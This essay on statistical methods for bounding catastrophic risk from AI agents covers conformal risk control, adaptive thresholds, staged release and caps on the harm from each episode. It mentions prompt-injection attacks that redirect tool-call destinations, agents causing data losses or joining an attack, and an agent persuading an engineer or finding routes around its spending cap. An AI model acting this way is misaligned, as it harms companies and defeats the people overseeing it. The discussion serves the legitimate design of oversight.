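In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the bias. One objection to the bias is that survival is itself evidence of a low risk. Suppose the people on one planet have a clean record and want to know whether the chance of an impact was 50% or 5%. Out of 1,000 planets, about 500 would have a clean record in the first case and 950 in the second, so a clean record is 1.9 times as likely under the lower risk. But if they take their own survival for granted, they count only planets with survivors and compare 500 out of 550 with 950 out of 955. A clean record is then only 1.09 times as likely under the lower risk.

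An outside observer who picked the planet beforehand would use the factor of 1.9. People on the planet should do the same if they treat their existence as evidence for theories under which more people like them exist, a principle called the self-indication assumption. Philosophers disagree about this principle, which is partly why the anthropic shadow is disputed.

Most catastrophes on the scale of California's legal threshold would leave plenty of people alive to record them, so the anthropic shadow hardly affects their estimated rate. Ordinary survivorship bias can still distort it. Suppose an AI agent causes a disastrous loss of data at 20 out of 1,000 companies, and 15 of those 20 close. A later survey of the remaining 985 companies would find five losses, a rate of about 0.5% instead of 2%. An analyst can avoid this error by starting with a list of every company that used the agent at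 the outset and finding out what happened to each, including those that closed.

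## What can still be guaranteed when the environment is not understood?

Some guarantees require no description of the environment. The most useful ones assume that past and future episodes are exchangeable. Others do not need that assumption but are weaker, which matters when the outcome is a catastrophe.

### Setting a threshold from past mistakes

Suppose a monitor gives each of the agent's tasks a risk score from 0 to 1, and an engineer reviews every task that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer harmful tasks through but makes more work for engineers. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) show how to choose such a threshold from n past tasks with known outcomes. If the loss from one task is never more than B, the company picks the least strict threshold for which

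(total loss that the n past tasks would have caused + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss from the next task is then at most α. The proof requires that all n + 1 tasks be exchangeable and that a stricter threshold never increase the loss.

In this example, the loss is 1 if a harmful task goes ahead without review and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. The company has 999 past tasks and wants α to be 1%.

| Engineers review tasks scoring above | Harmful tasks let through, out of 999 | Value of the formula |
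|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24 | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.1% |

The company chooses 0.7. This works because the next task and the 999 make 1,000 tasks, and the next task is equally likely to be any of them. If the monitor would let through at most ten harmful tasks out of the 1,000, the next task has at most a ten in 1,000 chance of being one of those ten. The company doesn't know the next task's outcome, so the formula adds B to cover the worst case.

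The condition about stricter thresholds might not hold if reviews sometimes delayed an urgent repair, because a lower threshold could then cause harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can be almost as large as B, whatever α the company chose.

### The smallest risk the method can certify

Even if no harmful task gets through, the formula gives 1/(n + 1). A company that wants to certify a risk of one in a million therefore needs 999,999 tasks with known outcomes, unless it sends every task for review.

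That is a third of the number the rule of three requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the records the company might have had. Suppose exactly one of a million episodes will be a catastrophe, and each is equally likely to be it. Before any episodes run, the last one has a one in a million chance of being the catastrophe, which is consistent with the guarantee. But if the first 999,999 episodes are clean, the last one is certain to be the catastrophe.

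*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which hidden text changes part of an agent's tool call, such as the account that receives a payment. Fields that say where money or a message goes made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on the average over all fields would therefore allow attackers to change about 8% of these destination fields, if they changed no others.

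The researchers instead set a separate threshold for each kind of field. They had 145 to 531 examples of destination fields per model, enough to certify risks of 0.2% to 0.7%. For passwords and other credentials they had at most 22 examples, and the smallest risk they could certify averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. They had to pool credentials with other rare, high-risk fields, so the guarantee covers the pool and not credentials alone.

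Other applications to language models include *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), which balances helpfulness against harmlessness. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists others from 2025, such as limiting toxic output and passing a case to a stronger AI judge when a weaker one is unsure.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, asks how many answers a model must withhold to meet a target. If 24% of its answers are wrong and the target is 10%, any method must withhold at least

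(0.24 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 15.6%

of them, even with a perfect score for telling good answers from bad. Kotte also set thresholds on one data set and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The answers missed the target in 14 of 16 cases, so the loss of exchangeability was not just a theoretical worry.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) deals with one kind of change, in which a new system replaces a safe old one. The bound from off-policy evaluation requires a maximum weight W, and the method enforces one by rejecting some of the new system's proposed actions. The old system's records determine how high W can be. Like off-policy evaluation, the method assumes that the environment responds the same way to both systems.

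### Controlling the average without exchangeability

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability altogether. Their method adjusts a setting a, which says how permissive the controls are, after every episode:

new a = old a + γ · (α − error)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and the error is 1 or 0. Each error tightens the controls by a large step, and each episode without one loosens them by a small step. If a falls below zero, the controls are so strict that no error is possible, so a can never go below −γ. Adding up all the steps over T episodes gives

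number of errors ≤ αT + a₁/γ + 1

where a₁ is the starting value of a. With α and a₁ both at 1% and γ at 0.005, the method allows at most 1,003 errors in 100,000 episodes. This holds even if an adversary chooses every episode.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share price volatility, using predicted ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. During the 2008 financial crisis, ranges from a fixed rule often missed the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adjusted ranges contained it close to 90% of the time.

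For a catastrophe rate of one in a million, the same formula allows only two errors in the first million episodes. The method achieves this by keeping the controls at their strictest for about a million episodes after a catastrophe, because a single catastrophe lowers *a* by about 0.005 and each clean episode raises it by only five in a billion. In practice, the company runs its agent until the first catastrophe and then uses it only with full review. The method can't prevent the first catastrophe, and it slowly loosens the controls until one happens.

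The company also has to learn of each error before the next episode. If it discovers a data loss three weeks later, the controls will have been loosening all that time. An adversary who is allowed 1,003 errors can also save them for the episodes with the most valuable records.

Kotte tried an online method of this type on the changed data sets, and it also missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. One problem is that the method counts a withheld answer as correct, so a model that withholds 90% of its answers and gets the rest wrong has an average error of 10% and meets a 10% target. The rule as printed in Kotte's paper also lets more answers through after an error, the reverse of what Gibbs and Candès do, so the experiment may not be a fair test of their method.

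### Low stakes and high stakes

Controlling the average makes sense if no single error matters much. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called such situations low-stakes. People care very little about any small number of the AI system's decisions, but they do care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage becomes serious.

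In the formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can matter and k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The aim is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, to be of the order of

ρ · k · √T

The loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. But the result is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. For an agent that only writes emails to customers, where a bad email costs at most $10 and the company retrains the agent every 10,000 emails, ρk is $100,000. If one deletion can cost $2 billion, ρk is at least $2 billion, and retraining the agent afterwards won't restore the data.

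Even in a low-stakes setting, thousands of small changes could add up to serious harm if nobody understands what each one does. The definition of low stakes excludes settings where an AI system can quickly take control of resources or corrupt its own training, which is one of the outcomes safety researchers worry about most.

### Taking the worst prior

In a high-stakes setting, the company wants to know the chance of no catastrophe during a fixed future period. Conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on this chance by using the worst prior that fits the analyst's few stated beliefs about p.

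Strigini (2025) gives an example in workshop slides. An engineer is 90% sure that the chance of an accident is at most one in ten million per mission, but if that is wrong, the chance could be as high as one in 100. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% on one in 100, which gives the next mission about a one in 1,000 chance of an accident.

Now suppose 1,000 missions go well. A rate of one in 100 would almost certainly have caused an accident by then, so it is no longer the worst case. The worst prior now puts the 10% on a rate close to one in 1,000, because a higher rate would probably have caused an accident already and a lower one is less dangerous. The bound on the next mission's risk falls to about one in 25,000.

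Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use a single belief, the probability P₀ that p is exactly zero. After n clean episodes, the chance that the next m are also clean is at least the smallest value, over all p, of

[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − p)^(n+m)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − p)^n]

The table gives the P₀ that an analyst must start with to reach a chosen level of confidence in the next stage of operation.

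| Size of the next stage, relative to the clean record | P₀ for 90% confidence | P₀ for 95% confidence | P₀ for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An analyst who is 50% sure that the system can never fail can use a failure-free record to reach 95% confidence that a small next stage will also be free of failures. To reach the same confidence for a stage ten times as large as the record, the analyst must already be 93% sure that the system can never fail. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend starting small, so that each stage builds the confidence needed for a somewhat larger one.

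The argument suits a self-driving crane in a factory, where a simple safety monitor could plausibly have no dangerous faults. For cars on public roads, the assumption becomes "p is very small" instead of "p is zero", and the method then works only for a short early period. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A single accident proves that p isn't zero and removes all the confidence built on that belief.

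An AI agent with access to a company's systems is much more like the car than the crane. The company may have good grounds for being 93% sure that a short program blocks every deletion, but it hardly has grounds for being that sure the agent will never cause a catastrophe. Prior assessments can also be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

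Evidence from another environment helps to a limited extent. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a driverless car that moves to a setting that is probably no more dangerous than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, the conservative confidence in the car's safety is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to 90%, where it levels off.

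### Releasing in stages

Aircraft makers already work in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had flown over 62 million. The tests can't justify confidence in a new type over its whole lifetime, but they might justify confidence in its first six months with a few aircraft. Experience from those months can then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

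An AI developer might likewise run a million episodes, see no catastrophe, and then run ten million more. The rule of three puts p below three in a million, so the second stage could cause 30 catastrophes on average. To keep the chance of any catastrophe below 5% at that bound, the developer could run only about 17,000 episodes in the second stage, or 1.7% of the first million. If every stage added 1.7% to the total, doubling it would take about 41 stages. To grow faster, the developer would need a prior belief like those in the table or would have to accept more risk.

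For example, a system with a p of one in four million has a 78% chance of passing the first stage, and then a 92% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in the second.

Staging can still limit the number of catastrophes if the developer notices the first one in time and stops. Suppose the second stage runs 100,000 episodes a day, p is three in a million, and data losses go unnoticed for three weeks. By the time the developer discovers the first loss, the agent will have completed another 2.1 million episodes and caused about six more losses.

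Somebody also has to stop the system in time. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian. A stop may also come too late if many episodes fail together, as when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined one attack. Finally, people must be able to recover from the first catastrophe, because otherwise releasing the system in stages only delays the loss.

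### Limiting the harm from each episode

The company could instead limit what the agent is able to do. If no episode can cause more than h of harm, then n episodes can cause at most

n · h

whatever p is, and even if the episodes are neither independent nor exchangeable. For example, a payment system could refuse to let the agent spend more than $100 per task. A million tasks could then waste at most $100 million. If all the agent's tasks also shared a budget of $1 million, they could waste at most $1 million.

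The company can limit access in a similar way, by letting each agent reach only one team's data. It can also make actions reversible. For example, deleted volumes could go for 60 days to a separate store that the agent has no command to empty. Since the company usually discovers a loss within about three weeks, it would have time to restore the data.

A limit on the possible loss also makes sampling more useful. In conformal risk control, the smallest certifiable expected loss is B/(n + 1), where B is the largest possible loss and n is the number of past episodes. With 9,999 past episodes and a possible loss of $2 billion, this minimum is $200,000 per episode. If a limit reduces the possible loss to $1,000, the minimum falls to $0.10 per episode.

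A limit per episode isn't enough if one cause can affect many episodes. A million agents that each cause $1,000 of damage for the same reason cause $1 billion in total, the amount of property damage named in California's law. The company also needs a limit on the total, or on how many agents run before somebody checks the results.

All these limits depend on claims about the environment, so they require a small world model. This model is much easier to check than one that predicts p, because it doesn't have to include how often disks fail or what the agent will choose to do. The company can try to spend more than $100, read the list of permissions, and use the agent's account to try to empty the store of deleted volumes. In some cases it could prove that the software enforces the limit.

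It is harder to show that the limit covers every way of causing harm. A spending cap, for example, would not stop an agent from renaming a server and causing a backup to fail, or from sending a message that reveals a password, because neither action costs money. An agent might also persuade an engineer to do what its own permissions forbid.

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the company has overlooked a route that bypasses the agent's budget, and that the agent would cause a $2 billion loss if such a route existed. The expected loss from the oversight is $2 million, twice the agent's entire budget. Cutting the budget further would do little for safety, so the company would do better to look for routes that bypass it.
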